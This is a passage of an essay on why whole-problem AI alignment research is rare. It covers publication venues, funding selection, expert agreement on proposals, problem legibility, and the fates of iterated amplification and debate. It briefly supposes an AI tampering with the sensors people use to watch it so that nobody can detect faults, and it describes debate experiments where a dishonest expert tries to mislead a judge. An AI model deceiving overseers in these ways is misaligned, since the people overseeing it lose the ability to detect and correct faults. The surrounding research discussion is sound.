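These papers show that academia has some place for whole-problem work, but it may accept only the parts of a programme that someone has already turned into a theorem. Much of the work comes earlier, when researchers are still deciding what the theorem should be about, and a student who spends three years on that stage and then gives up has little to show for it.

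Publishing only the theorem also has drawbacks. The debate proof assumes that arguments are stable and that a judge can assess the final small claims. It doesn't establish that real disputes about economics or computer security are stable, or that a model trained on correct verdicts would develop the right motives. A theory reviewer has no reason to ask about either, since the proof is correct regardless. A programme that follows what theory venues accept could produce many proofs but little work on whether their assumptions hold.

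Some useful work also has too little new mathematics for a theory conference. Abram Demski's paper on when a decision theory would choose to keep using itself appeared in the proceedings of a specialist alignment conference. Its reviewer, in a review reproduced by *An Alignment Journal*, wrote that the proofs might strike readers looking for new mathematics as "anticlimactic", and that the paper's contribution was to clarify concepts by formalising them. Another paper reviewed there shows when the outputs of random neural networks are nearly independent of each other, and uses this to propose a test case for one of ARC's conjectures. Its reviewer called the mathematics a fairly straightforward extension of known results, but useful. Theorists could easily fit that paper into an existing literature, but Demski's needs readers who already care about the question.

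On the other hand, writing for an established field exposes the work to people who know the relevant literature. According to *Proceedings of ILIAD*, some academics think alignment researchers are sloppy, reinvent old results and avoid the strongest criticism. The ILIAD organisers find a lot of truth in this and in the reverse complaint that academics are slow and avoid the hard problems. A researcher who has to convince a learning theorist will at least find out whether the result is new. It's less clear that publication brings recruits. The learning-theoretic agenda didn't grow between Arb Research's two surveys, though the second came too soon after the COLT paper to tell whether the paper would attract anyone.

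### Conferences and journals for alignment theory

The other remedy is to build venues with reviewers who already care about these questions. ILIAD is a conference on mathematical approaches to alignment. About 120 people attended the first one, in Berkeley in 2024, and the organisers ran a second in August 2025. *Announcing* gives dates of 3–7 August 2026 for the third, with a planned attendance of 150–200. Its topics include agent foundations, debate and scalable oversight. Participants propose and lead their own sessions, so they can present an idea well before it is developed enough for a paper.

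The first proceedings contained nine workshop papers and took more than eight months to appear, a delay the organisers called "silly". They had randomly assigned each author two other submissions to review, and many people reviewed work outside their expertise. The organisers had also been unsure whether enough people would submit, but enough did. Nine papers is not many, but the three big conferences together accepted only 27 on agent foundations in more than seven years.

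For the second proceedings, which included Demski's paper and the one on random networks, the organisers offered $200 for a useful review and $400 for an excellent one, plus $100 to one reviewer per paper for a public summary of its strengths and weaknesses. This came to about $850 a paper. Paying for reviews addresses an old doubt about whether peer review helps at all. A commenter with several physics publications replied to an earlier proposal, *The case for a journal of AI alignment*, that the only useful feedback they had ever had from a reviewer was about a typo.

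The same organisers helped launch *The Alignment Journal*, which has a broader scope and plans to pay more. MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced in the journal on 22 October that it was open for submissions. It is too new to have much of a record, but its website lists a paper under review on how to delegate approval of an AI's actions to other AIs that may themselves be misaligned.

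The journal's rules nearly reverse the incentives at a machine-learning conference. According to *The Alignment Journal*, a post on the journal's scope, the editors want claims that would still matter if any particular model, dataset or benchmark disappeared. They will reject without review benchmark and dataset papers, capability evaluations that make no theoretical advance, and interpretability results that only report what someone found in a model. They also want negative results, including attempts to formalise an idea that failed for a reason the author can explain. Of these rules, the one on negative results could matter most. In the calculation by Foster and colleagues, a failed project earns nothing, but under this rule a student who spent two years on the wrong definition could still publish a good account of why it didn't work.

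A specialist venue doesn't automatically attract whole-problem work. The 2026 alignment track at AAAI included talks on a benchmark for manipulative design in language models and a dataset of flawed reasoning for oversight research, according to AAAI's *AIA track oral talks 1* (2025). Both look useful, but the Alignment Journal would probably have rejected them.

The journal also won't publish some whole-problem work. Its editors will reject essays that set out a research agenda unless they make a strong technical or conceptual contribution, and many programmes start with an essay like that. A reader of *An Alignment Journal*, the organisers' first announcement of the project, asked whether they would take very speculative philosophy, where even the author isn't yet sure what the argument is. One of the organisers replied that a new journal in a technical field takes a risk by publishing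 work with less objective standards, and that even "a slight perception of softness" could hurt it early on. That caution makes sense, because the journal can only help someone's career if people outside alignment respect it, but it again makes the least finished work the hardest to publish.

Independent reviewers may also be hard to find. Kosoy is one of the eight senior editors, and Christiano and Irving are on the advisory board. They know the subject, but when a programme has three to five people, almost anyone qualified to review a paper on it will have worked with the author. The organisers hope to bring in reviewers from neighbouring fields, which should help more with checking proofs than with judging whether a result matters for alignment.

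For a student, the bigger worry is that work published in the journal can't also be published elsewhere, including at NeurIPS or COLT, which hiring committees already know. This restriction is riskiest for researchers who still need a job. The organisers recognise that it may put off researchers who are wary of a new journal.

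## Progress that is hard to judge

Researchers who live on grants don't have to publish in journals, but they need a funder to renew the grant. The funder can usually see whether a project has produced anything, but it is much harder to tell whether the project has brought anyone closer to aligning a very capable AI. John Wentworth, who works on natural abstractions, thinks this difference explains a lot about what the field works on. In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), he accuses most AI safety researchers of "streetlighting". The word comes from a joke about a drunk who loses his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because that's where the light is.

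### Alice and Bob

Wentworth imagines two new researchers with computer science degrees, each on a short grant or a training programme. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to reveal information it has when people can't check that information themselves. Bob works on debate. After a few months, Alice understands much better why her problem is hard. She correctly sees that she isn't getting closer to solving it and moves to technical governance. Bob has some toy results to show and feels he is making progress, so he carries on and funders keep paying him.

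Funders can easily see that Bob is producing something, but they can hardly measure how much his work helps humanity survive. When this happens across a field, most people end up working on easy problems, whether or not those problems matter, even if nobody is lazy or dishonest. Wentworth points out that under this model the easy problems could still turn out to be the right ones.

Wentworth's story about Bob is hard to use as an explanation of why whole-problem work is rare, because Bob works on debate, which is on most lists of whole-problem paradigms. The model sorts problems by how soon researchers have something to show, and some whole-problem work gives them something early. Wentworth also says that Bob has made no progress on any likely bottleneck, but that is his opinion of debate and doesn't follow from the model. The theorem on prover-estimator debate is a decent reply to that opinion,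 since it deals with a known obstacle, at least for stable arguments.

An example with invented numbers illustrates how strong the selection could be. Suppose 100 people start on an easier problem and 100 on a harder one, and each person needs a visible result in every funding round to stay. The chance of getting one is 0.7 per round on the easier problem and 0.2 on the harder one. After three rounds, an average of 100 × 0.7³ ≈ 34 people remain on the easier problem and 100 × 0.2³ = 0.8 on the harder one. A 3.5-fold difference in the chance of a result each round has become a roughly 43-fold difference in the number of people remaining.

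This finding depends heavily on assuming that a person loses funding after one round without a result, and that rounds are independent, with the same odds for everyone. The table shows the findings without these assumptions.

| Assumption | Left on easier problem | Left on harder problem |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone needs a result in every round | 34 | 1 |
| One result in three rounds is enough | 97 | 49 |
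| Some people always get results and the rest never do | 70 | 20 |

In the second row, funders wait three rounds before deciding, and the gap shrinks to about two to one. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute showed its biologists the same kind of patience.

In the third row, the average chance in the first round is still 0.7 or 0.2, but it now reflects differences between people. On the harder problem, 20 of the 100 can make progress and always produce something, while the other 80 never do. Selection then removes only those 80, as it arguably should. The truth is presumably somewhere between the first and third rows, and a funder who has seen only one round can't tell which row is closer.

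The calculation also follows a single group of starters, while real fields keep recruiting. If 100 new people started on each problem every round, with the original odds, the number of people working on each would settle at about 333 and 125, a ratio of less than three to one. The earlier headcounts suggest that whole-problem researchers are outnumbered by more than ten to one. Harsher odds could produce that ratio, but it seems more likely that few people start on the harder problems at all.

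Wentworth also applies the selection model to theories. In one example, the head of an AI company wants to win the race to build very capable AI and also needs a safety strategy. One adviser thinks alignment is so difficult that racing is out of the question. Another adviser's views can be loosely read as allowing it in some circumstances. The company adopts the second adviser's theory, and the version that spreads among its staff is even friendlier to racing than the original. This kind of selection would favour approaches that let development continue in the meantime. It wouldn't necessarily work against whole-problem paradigms, since a company could adopt one of those too.

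### Turning away at the start

Wentworth's second model is about newcomers who never properly begin. Carol is also interested in eliciting latent knowledge. She notices that an AI could tamper with the sensors people use to watch it. In an extreme case, nobody could detect that anything was wrong, so developers couldn't find a fault, fix it and try again, and they would have no reliable signal to train on. Carol briefly wonders whether some solution could work without accurate sensors. Wentworth thinks this is the first time she considers the real problem. She sees nowhere to start and goes back to something easier within seconds.

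Carol comes up with her reasons afterwards. She might add a simplifying assumption and claim the problem is impossible without it. She might say the easier version is useful marginal progress, or that it will help with near-term AIs, which can then solve the harder version. Most often, according to Wentworth, she never asks whether the easier work helps solve the harder version, because the people around her treat it as useful.

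A longer grant would help Alice, who lacked results, but Carol would spend it on the easier problem. For cases like Carol's, Wentworth proposes recruiting people with enough technical background to quickly see how to start on the hard problem, so that they have less reason to switch to an easier one.

The evidence for this second model is thin. It comes mostly from Wentworth's own conversations with researchers, plus a workshop on solving levels of the puzzle game *Baba Is You* on the first try. Participants apparently fell very reliably into adding an assumption and calling the problem impossible without it.

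The model is also hard to test, because a researcher who has thought carefully about strategy may give the same reasons as Carol. ARC, for example, made a large simplification when it moved from language models to small networks with random weights. An outsider could describe this as turning away from the hard problem, while ARC would say that the theory for large networks depends on it. Deciding who is right requires examining the argument that connects the small networks to the large ones. Wentworth says that a person who is turning away will always find another rationalisation, but if so, no answer a researcher gives could count against the model.

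### Objections to Wentworth's account

When readers reviewed the essay about a year after it appeared, one gave it −4 points and argued that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is "correct prioritization by tractability". Suppose solving the harder of two problems would be worth ten times as much as solving the easier one, but a researcher has a 1% chance of solving the harder one and a 30% chance of solving the easier one. Working on the easier problem is then worth three times as much in expectation, so the researcher is right to choose it.

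Wentworth would presumably reject the factor of ten. He thinks most of the easier work does nothing about the likely bottlenecks, and a high chance of solving a problem doesn't help if the solution is worthless. So the disagreement is about whether narrow results help align much more capable AI. Neither of his models is relevant to that question. *The Field of AI Alignment* assumes streetlighting and refers readers elsewhere for the arguments.

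The same reviewer complained of "armchair psychologizing", meaning that Wentworth explains disagreement by what is wrong with the people who disagree. Wentworth partly concedes this when he apologises in advance for speculating about what goes on in researchers' heads and admits that it is unfair to them. The complaint is a serious problem for the story about Carol, which is entirely about an unacknowledged motive. It matters much less for Alice and Bob, who could both be honest and clear-headed and still end up where they do.

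Leo Gao raised another objection in a comment on the original essay. He argued that in many fields most work is predictably poor, partly because of bad incentives, and a few people do good work anyway. If so, many weak alignment papers aren't evidence that the field has failed, and expecting better would hold it to an unusually high standard. Gao is probably right about average quality, but his argument relies on the few good people being able to continue, and in the first row of the table almost nobody working on the harder problem can. His argument is most reassuring if the third row is closer to the truth.

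A more favourable reviewer gave the essay +4 and found its points about both streetlighting and turning away insightful, but thought that people with well-developed curiosity and research taste can do great alignment work without directly trying to solve the whole problem. The reviewer also suggested that it may be a mistake to treat alignment as one big problem to solve when the field could aim for deep scientific understanding. On that view, a shortage of whole-problem paradigms would be less worrying, since the understanding they need could come from people who weren't working on them.

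### How well experts judge proposals

Both of Wentworth's models assume that nobody can easily tell important alignment work from unimportant work. In *TASTE* (August 2026), the best direct test of anything like this assumption, Baig, Joren and Benton built a benchmark to find out whether AI models share the preferences of experienced safety researchers. They first had to measure how far the researchers agreed with each other.

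The study started with 93 research proposals written for the Anthropic Fellows Program, a four-month fellowship in empirical AI safety. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred questions that might have prompted these proposals, then wrote 135 new proposals in answer to 45 such questions. Ten safety researchers with between six months and four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5 and said how confident they were. Four of them scored each proposal alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and then revised their scores.

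Before the discussions, two researchers who compared the same pair of proposals preferred the same one 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Baig and colleagues found agreement clearly above chance only among judgements that researchers had revised after discussion and marked as strongly confident, where it reached 68%. These made up 65 of the 353 comparisons after discussion.

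The benchmark keeps only the clearest cases. It includes a pair of proposals only if one researcher, after discussion, was strongly confident about both and scored them at least two points apart. With a limit of ten pairs per proposal, that left 92 pairs. To estimate how well a human expert would do on them, Baig and colleagues compared that researcher's preferences with scores from people who hadn't taken part in the same discussion, and the two matched 77% of the time. This headline figure for human experts therefore covers only pairs they chose because the answer looked clear. A funder who asks one expert about an ordinary pair should expect a second to disagree about half the time.

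Transcripts of the discussions help to explain why. In 17% of disagreements, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one didn't know about relevant earlier work. More careful reading could fix both. But 23% came from different expectations about the world, such as how well a technique would generalise or how future AIs would behave, and 21% came from weighing importance, tractability and novelty differently. An hour's conversation is unlikely to settle these last two kinds of disagreement.

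These proposals were for short empirical projects, and every rater did empirical work. A programme like Kosoy's depends much more on expectations about future AI, so experts would probably agree even less about it. On the other hand, each rater had only 90 minutes to assess 15 proposals alone, or six minutes per proposal, and another four minutes to discuss each one. A funder who spends a week on a programme and speaks to its critics might judge it much better. Finished work may also be easier to judge than a plan.

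### Agreement and correctness

Nobody carried out the projects in these 92 pairs to see which was more useful, so the benchmark's correct answer for each pair is the project that one confident researcher preferred.

Disagreement between judges still limits how accurate they can be. If one of two proposals is better, then whenever two judges disagree about which, one of them must be wrong. At 53% agreement, they disagree on 47 of every 100 pairs, so they make at least 47 errors in 200 judgments, and their average accuracy can't be above about 76%. At 77% agreement, the limit rises to about 88%.

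Agreement does not guarantee accuracy, because two judges can make the same mistake. If their errors are independent, 77% agreement implies that each is right about 87% of the time. If they share the same training and favourite methods, they could agree 77% of the time and be wrong in most of those cases. All ten raters came from two organisations, the MATS fellowship and the Constellation research centre, and Baig and colleagues warn that the raters' views may not represent those of other safety researchers. Shared mistakes are the greater worry for whole-problem work, because researchers in a mostly empirical field could sincerely and consistently agree in ranking conceptual proposals too low.

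The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, matched the labels 60% of the time. Random guessing on 92 pairs would score between about 40% and 60% on 19 tries out of 20, so this is barely distinguishable from chance, and every other model fell within that range. Swapping the order of two proposals could shift a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite a rubric in their instructions against doing so.

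These low scores don't prove that the models' judgement is bad, because the benchmark measures agreement with the raters. A model with better judgement than the raters would also disagree with them and lose points for it.

An AI system or a young researcher can get better at answering questions that experiments can settle by making many predictions and checking them. Nobody can yet check predictions about which research programme will align a superintelligent AI.

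### Judging arguments instead of programmes

Outsiders may still be able to judge parts of a programme. In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) studied questions that have no accessible right answer and no accepted method for finding one, but on which people can make progress by argument. They propose that arguments about such questions are easier to judge than the conclusions. For example, philosophers have never settled whether utilitarianism is true, but its supporters and opponents largely agree on which objections need an answer.

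They collected 951 critiques of short position texts on topics that included AI safety and decision theory. Raters scored each critique on several scales, such as how central its target was to the position and how successfully it attacked that target.

One text claims to derive a moral conclusion from two purely factual premises, that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline and that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. One critique locates a hidden "ought" in the second premise, because calling all her beliefs true endorses her moral beliefs as well. Three raters gave this critique overall scores of 0.95, 1 and 1 out of 1. Another critique locates the "ought" in the first premise, which sounds plausible but is wrong, because that premise only reports what someone believes. The same raters gave it 0, 0 and 0.05.

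Three people agreed almost perfectly here on a question of pure argument, whereas agreement on research proposals was about what chance would produce. But this is a single example, and a short logical puzzle is unusually clear-cut. The raters were also close collaborators, and one of them, Emery Cooper, supplied 946 of the 1,458 ratings. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings are partly subjective.

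If the idea holds up, it suggests a better way to assess whole-problem work. A funder who can't tell whether amplification will succeed could ask whether a particular objection is sound, whether the programme has answered it, and whether that answer depends on an undefended assumption. Alice's months of work might also have some value. She solved nothing, but she came to understand much better why her problem is hard, and if she wrote that down, others could check her reasoning.

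This would help funders catch bad reasoning, but not decide which programme to support. Two programmes could both survive every objection so far and still have very different chances of success.

### Problems that decision-makers can't see

So far, "illegible" has described progress that outsiders can't recognise. Wei Dai, a long-standing writer on AI safety, applies the word to problems instead. In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025), he calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can understand it, and illegible if it is obscure to them or falls in a common blind spot. A problem can be legible in this sense even when progress on it is hard to judge. For example, most company leaders have heard that an AI might pursue the wrong goals, so that problem is fairly legible, but very few people could judge whether Kosoy made progress on it last year.

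Dai's distinction leads to the argument that work on legible problems can do harm. Leaders are unlikely to deploy a very capable AI while a problem they understand looks unsolved. Solving that problem removes a reason to wait, which leaves less time for the problems they can't see. Suppose the legible problems would take six years to solve and an illegible one would take eight. If companies deploy as soon as the legible problems look solved, they deploy two years before the illegible one is solved. If extra researchers solve the legible problems in four years instead, companies deploy four years too early.

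Dai concludes that making an illegible problem legible is almost as good as solving it, because leaders would then wait. He thinks this is usually better than working on the problem directly, since a company is unlikely to adopt a solution to a problem it doesn't recognise. He adds that problems hidden from leaders are probably also hidden from researchers and funders, so few people work on them.

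Dai's reasoning isn't quite an argument for whole-problem paradigms. He asks whether some problems are even less legible than aligning AI at any scale, and these might be more valuable to work on. Someone who accepted his reasoning might leave Kosoy's programme to explain a neglected problem to policymakers, as readily as they would leave work on a deception probe.

Several replies dispute the premise that leaders will wait. One commenter called it the "halt assumption" and pointed out that development continues even though unsolved alignment problems are already visible. In 2025, Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, called itself MechaHitler, and about a week later the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI. If companies deploy regardless, solving a legible problem does little to hasten deployment and makes the deployed AI at least somewhat safer. Another commenter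 added that people with the right incentives can fail to notice even obvious problems. These replies seem strong, but Dai's argument requires only that visible problems delay deployment somewhat, which they could still do in some cases.

Dai himself gives a counterargument, which he attributes to Christiano, that legible problems may be prerequisites for less legible ones. Developers who train current models on human ratings gain knowledge and skills they may need to supervise much stronger models. Dai questions how far this dependence goes and how promising the existing approaches to stronger models are. Another reply was that problems become legible gradually, and that working on a half-understood problem is a good way to help others understand it.

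One commenter agreed that work on legible problems can be harmful but gave a more direct reason, that training on human ratings makes the hidden problems worse. A plausible mechanism is that raters penalise the faults they notice, so the ones they miss survive. This argument doesn't depend on how leaders respond, but it counts only against methods that make hidden problems worse.

One of Dai's critics also asked for examples of alignment problems that had once looked like navel-gazing and now looked obviously important. The critic suggested that a problem's legibility might be a fairly good guide to its importance, in which case Dai's advice would draw scarce researchers away from urgent work. Dai listed problems he had tried to make more legible over the years, some of which had become so. When he pointed to open philosophical questions, the critic replied that most of them could wait until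 after people had built a very capable AI, provided that it accepted correction. Dai replied that whoever controlled such a system could still do harm if moral questions remained unsolved.

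## Research programmes that depend on one person

A funder who pays for several more talented people to join a promising whole-problem programme may not speed it up. Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, argued in 2023 that alignment researchers don't "stack", meaning that making a team four times as large doesn't cut the time it needs to roughly a quarter. He thought that people capable of leading alignment research nearly always set off in their own direction. He reported that he had tried several ways of getting such people to lead work in the same direction and had failed.

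He didn't think anyone was doing anything particularly wrong. The space of possible approaches is very large, and most people can't make progress without an intuition to guide them. Few people have an intuition that might lead to a solution, and those who do usually head in a new direction. Sometimes a researcher does join an existing agenda, as Alexander Appel did when he worked with Kosoy on regret bounds. But even with a collaborator who could prove theorems alongside Kosoy, the learning-theoretic agenda has stayed tiny.

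### Thirty years of work or many small bets

Soares illustrated the problem with what he called a "crappy toy model", in which every programme succeeds after 30 years of study along its own path. If the first programme began in 2010, it finishes in 2040, and any programme started later finishes after that. In this model, recruiting more leaders would not bring success any sooner, so the better strategy is to gain time, for example by slowing the development of very capable AI.

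Several commenters preferred a model of independent bets, in which most programmes fail and nobody knows which ones will until someone tries them. If each has a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. On this model it hardly matters that researchers don't stack, and a funder should want new people to start new programmes. One commenter said that trying many programmes might be the right choice even if researchers could stack. Another simulated programmes whose value varied enormously, and found that the value of the best one rose roughly in proportion to the number tried.

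The thirty-year model gives such a bleak answer because it assumes every programme takes exactly 30 years. The table also includes a version in which every programme still succeeds and the average length is 30 years, but any length between 10 and 50 years is equally likely.

| Assumption | One programme | Ten programmes |
|---|---|---|
| Each succeeds after exactly 30 years | 30 years | 30 years |
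| Each succeeds after 10 to 50 years | 30 years on average | About 14 years on average until the first succeeds |
| Each has a 5% chance of success | 5% | 40% |
| As above, but half collapse when the originator leaves | 2.5% | 22% |

If programmes vary in length, running ten of them cuts the expected wait by more than half, but can never cut it below ten years. One commenter made the more general point that a field can benefit a lot from parallel work and still need a minimum amount of time. Soares could therefore be right that alignment can't be rushed but wrong that new programmes don't help.

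The figure of 40% also depends on the programmes succeeding or failing independently. Suppose there is a 50% chance that very capable AI arrives too soon for any programme to be ready, and that otherwise each has a 10% chance of success. Each still has a 5% chance overall, but the chance that at least one of the ten succeeds falls to about 33%. That drop is fairly small, but it would be much larger if all ten programmes shared one mistaken assumption.

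The people who replied disagreed about whether the field needed more research directions. One commenter thought that very capable AI was so close that researchers should strengthen the existing programmes and persuade AI companies to use them. Another thought that many more people could start something new, since most of those the commenter had talked to already had their own research intuitions. They held back because they believed, usually correctly in the commenter's view, that they had to fit someone else's idea of alignment research to get paid. Some also felt that they weren't allowed to choose their own direction. The commenter had found that it sometimes helped to tell them "Go for it!", or to hand them a post-it note that said "Hero Licence".

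The two models have very different implications for the small number of people in whole-problem work. If programmes are independent bets, it is fine for each to have only a few people, and the shortage is of programmes. But a programme with one leader is easy to lose. In the last row of the table, half of the originators leave before their programmes can succeed and nobody continues their work, which reduces the chance that at least one of the ten succeeds from 40% to 22%. In practice, the loss depends on whether someone else can take over.

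### What an originator knows

*Tacit knowledge* is knowledge that a person uses but hasn't written down, and perhaps couldn't. The originator of a programme knows which objections they have considered, which variants they tried and dropped, and why. They also have a sense of what would count as progress. A successor who has only the published papers may spend a year on a variant that the originator abandoned after a week, or solve a problem that no longer matters to the plan.

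In *AMA*, an online question-and-answer session from 2021, Christiano described a "big gap" between what he had written up and what he would like to write up. His favourite idea that he hadn't written up was that "epistemic competitiveness" is really important for alignment. Epistemic competitiveness means, roughly, that people overseeing an AI should be able to find out what the AI knows. When asked in the same session about mathematical work such as Kosoy's, he doubted that its algorithms would apply directly to alignment, partly because he saw no adequate source of rewards that didn't depend on epistemic competitiveness. A reader trying to check this judgement would therefore have needed an idea that he hadn't properly explained in public.

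He was also proud of the steps that had led him to iterated amplification and then to a clear picture of its limits. He said some of those steps had been really hard at the time, but basically all of them now felt obvious. That makes it hard to write instructions for a successor, because people seldom explain what seems obvious to them.

The problem extends beyond Christiano. He thought that MIRI's researchers had many ideas they hadn't really written up, including hard-to-articulate views about why machine learning would produce systems that pursue goals. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano* describes many of his disagreements with MIRI as messy and not yet precise. Christiano thought he could probably explain the views of Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, about as well as anyone outside the institute, but Yudkowsky had recently surprised him with an opinion about which reasoning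 tasks would be hard for language models.

This is good evidence that important parts of these programmes were never written down, but weaker evidence that the missing parts stopped anyone from continuing them. Experts in every field know more than they publish, and most fields survive when an expert leaves, usually because several other people know the same things.

### Who worked on iterated amplification

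Christiano was never the only person working on amplification. He wrote the 2018 paper with Buck Shlegeris, who did the work while at OpenAI, and Dario Amodei. Geoffrey Irving, who originated debate, was on the same alignment team. *What just happened?*, a critical history by a former OpenAI researcher, describes amplification, debate and a similar proposal by Jan Leike as the three main ideas for scalable oversight around 2018. Amplification was "by far the most-discussed" of them among alignment researchers.

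But most of the team's engineering went into training language models from human feedback, and the people who had worked on amplification soon moved on. Shlegeris now runs Redwood Research, which works on control. Irving's move to Google DeepMind left Christiano managing the alignment team, and Christiano says he would probably have left OpenAI sooner otherwise. Amodei left at the end of 2020 and co-founded Anthropic. Christiano announced his departure a few weeks later, and a commenter on *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI* wondered what alignment research the company still had.

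The other group was at Ought, a non-profit run by Andreas Stuhlmüller, with Christiano on its board. In 2018, Stuhlmüller and four colleagues were working on *factored cognition*, the idea that a group can do a complex intellectual task even if each member sees only a small part of it. Amplification assumes that tasks can be split up this way, and Ought could test that assumption with people, without using machine learning. Christiano and colleagues had used a hard-coded algorithm in place of the person, so Ought was working on the largest gap in their results.

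Stuhlmüller acknowledged that early experiments were small and used volunteers who already knew what amplification was and what problem it was meant to solve. He planned to switch to contractors, partly to run longer experiments. By October 2019, more than 60 participants were together working over 150 hours a week. Ought had also switched from having participants split up a task and produce an answer to having them split up the job of judging experts' answers.

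In one experiment, a judge had to decide what a music reviewer thought of an album, but could read at most 650 characters. Two experts who had read the whole review offered competing answers. One was honest, and the other tried to make the judge accept a plausible but wrong answer. Both could quote the review, but neither could misquote it or lie about where a quotation came from. The judge could ask up to six questions before deciding. The experts again gave two answers to each question, and a different judge chose between them in the same way. This continued until a judge could decide without asking more questions.

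A later experiment used short arguments for claims about film reviews. Each participant saw a single step of an argument, without the review or the other steps, and judged whether it was valid. The method caught some bad arguments because people could see that a step was implausible. But participants often disagreed, and Ought called the method brittle in its current form, even for arguments of one to five steps. Amplification would need far larger trees. Ought expected better results from larger trees, more kinds of evidence and different guidelines for participants.

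These results give amplification little support, but they don't refute it. A commenter observed that Ought tended to try things that would help build a case for safety if they worked, rather than things whose failure would show that factored cognition can't work. Ought had talked about further experiments, but a reader who looked for the results couldn't find any. Ought also built a system on GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, that split questions into parts and searched Google for each part. The system answered about 30% of a standard set of questions correctly, which is little evidence of what a current model could do.

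Ought then concentrated on Elicit, a language-model research assistant that used some of the same ideas. A forum user asked whether anyone was still researching factored cognition apart from Elicit. In *All of stuhlmueller's Comments + Replies*, Stuhlmüller named two people who were explicitly interested in working on it, Sam Bowman at New York University and Alex Gray at OpenAI, and pointed to machine-learning work that used similar methods under other names. But no organisation had taken over the programme. William Saunders, who joined Ought as a machine-learning engineer in 2019, was at OpenAI by 2021, working on a version of GPT that could browse the web.

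### Why amplification had no successor

Even if the programme needed Christiano, his departure from OpenAI doesn't fully explain why it didn't continue. He says he left mainly to do more conceptual and theoretical work, so he could in principle have kept working on amplification elsewhere. Instead he founded ARC to work on something else, having reached what he considered a clear picture of amplification's limits. He understood the programme best and had decided it wasn't enough, so anyone thinking of continuing it would have had to disagree with him. In the earlier interview with AI Impacts, he had argued that amplification would probably share subproblems with whatever turned out to be important, even if it wasn't the answer itself. That is a reason to study the subproblems, which people can do without continuing the programme.

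The 2018 paper lists the simplifications that later work would have to remove, so a lack of written next steps doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle. Researchers would have to replace the hard-coded algorithm with people, move to tasks where nobody can compute the right answer, and choose training questions broad enough to cover every subquestion that might come up. They would probably also have to train the model on rewards instead of having it imitate the group. A new team could have started on that list without asking Christiano what to do, although it might have needed him to judge whether a disappointing result meant the approach couldn't work.

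ARC offers a more direct test of whether a programme can continue without its originator's full attention. In 2021, Christiano wanted to hire perhaps two researchers that year. He described a scenario in which things went well and ARC doubled in size every one to two years for a while, and said he would be surprised if he wanted to stop growing at fewer than ten people. According to the OpenAI Foundation, which has since appointed him to its board, he is now a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body. ARC's theoretical work has continued, with Jacob Hilton among those leading it, but the 2025 count put ARC at four FTEs. An evaluations team that ARC built became a separate organisation, METR. So a programme can continue when its originator turns to other things, at least if he first works alongside his successors for some years, but it is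 less clear that it can grow.

### How debate moved between institutions

Debate came from the same OpenAI team in the same year, and it has lasted much better. Researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute have worked on it, as have theorists who normally study algorithms and game theory.

Much of this movement was Irving changing jobs. He went from OpenAI to Google DeepMind and later to the UK AI Security Institute, and debate research went with him. A programme that follows its originator between employers may still depend on him completely. But debate research also continued at the places he left, which shows that other people became able to lead parts of it. Barnes was still working on debate at OpenAI after he had gone. Google DeepMind still has people working on it, and two of them, Jonah Brown-Cohen and Georgios Piliouras, wrote the 2025 paper on prover-estimator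 debate with Irving.

One likely reason is that debate is a game with explicit rules, two players, a judge and a winner, so a newcomer can ask what happens when both players play as well as possible. Irving, Christiano and Amodei gave a first answer in 2018, using an analogy with complexity theory, which classifies problems by the computing resources needed to solve them. They modelled the judge as an algorithm that finishes in a reasonable (polynomial) number of steps. If one AI supplies an answer with supporting evidence, the judge can check it for problems in a class called NP, which includes many scheduling and routing puzzles. If two AIs debate optimally, the judge can decide any problem in PSPACE, which theorists believe is a much larger class. It contains the problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory but possibly an enormous amount of time.

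A theorist can build on that result without knowing what Irving was thinking. For example, the hidden-flaw problem that later led to prover-estimator debate was a definite fault in the debate game, and anyone could try to repair it by changing the rules. The earlier failure defined what a repair had to do, so nobody had to ask Irving whether the new version was progress.

Debate is also fairly easy to try with people or current models. An experimenter picks questions with known answers, hides some of the information from the judge and measures how often the judge chooses correctly. Ought's experiment with the music reviews had nearly this form, even though Ought had set out to study factored cognition. A similar experiment on amplification would have to test whether a person has split a problem up well. That depends on the person's skill and on how many more levels of splitting would follow,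 so a bad result is harder to interpret.

Two programmes are too few to support a firm rule. Debate may have lasted because researchers thought it was the better idea, or because Irving kept finding employers who would pay for it while Christiano lost interest in amplification. The two are also closely related, so researchers working on debate probably still use some of what people learned from amplification.

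### When a leading scientist dies

An originator who stays can also discourage other researchers. In the 2021 session, someone asked Christiano to imagine that his research had turned out to be bad for the long-term future and explain why. He thought the most plausible explanation was that he had crowded out people who would have done a better job. They might have been annoyed at feeling they had to engage with his writing to be taken seriously, or lost interest because he had already claimed the credit for an idea.

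*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) looked for an effect like this in the life sciences. It studied 452 eminent scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research, at a median age of 61. For each paper that one of these scientists had led in the last five years of life, an algorithm found other papers on the same topic by comparing their words and subject labels, and each resulting set of papers counted as a subfield. The study compared these 3,076 subfields with 31,142 similar ones whose eminent scientist was still alive.

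After a star scientist died, papers in the subfield by their former co-authors fell by 20.7% relative to the comparison group, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%. The number of papers by non-collaborators in the most-cited 1% rose even more, by about 38%. Most of the additional papers came from scientists who had done little or no work in the subfield before, and the growth was in papers that cited nothing from the subfield's earlier literature.

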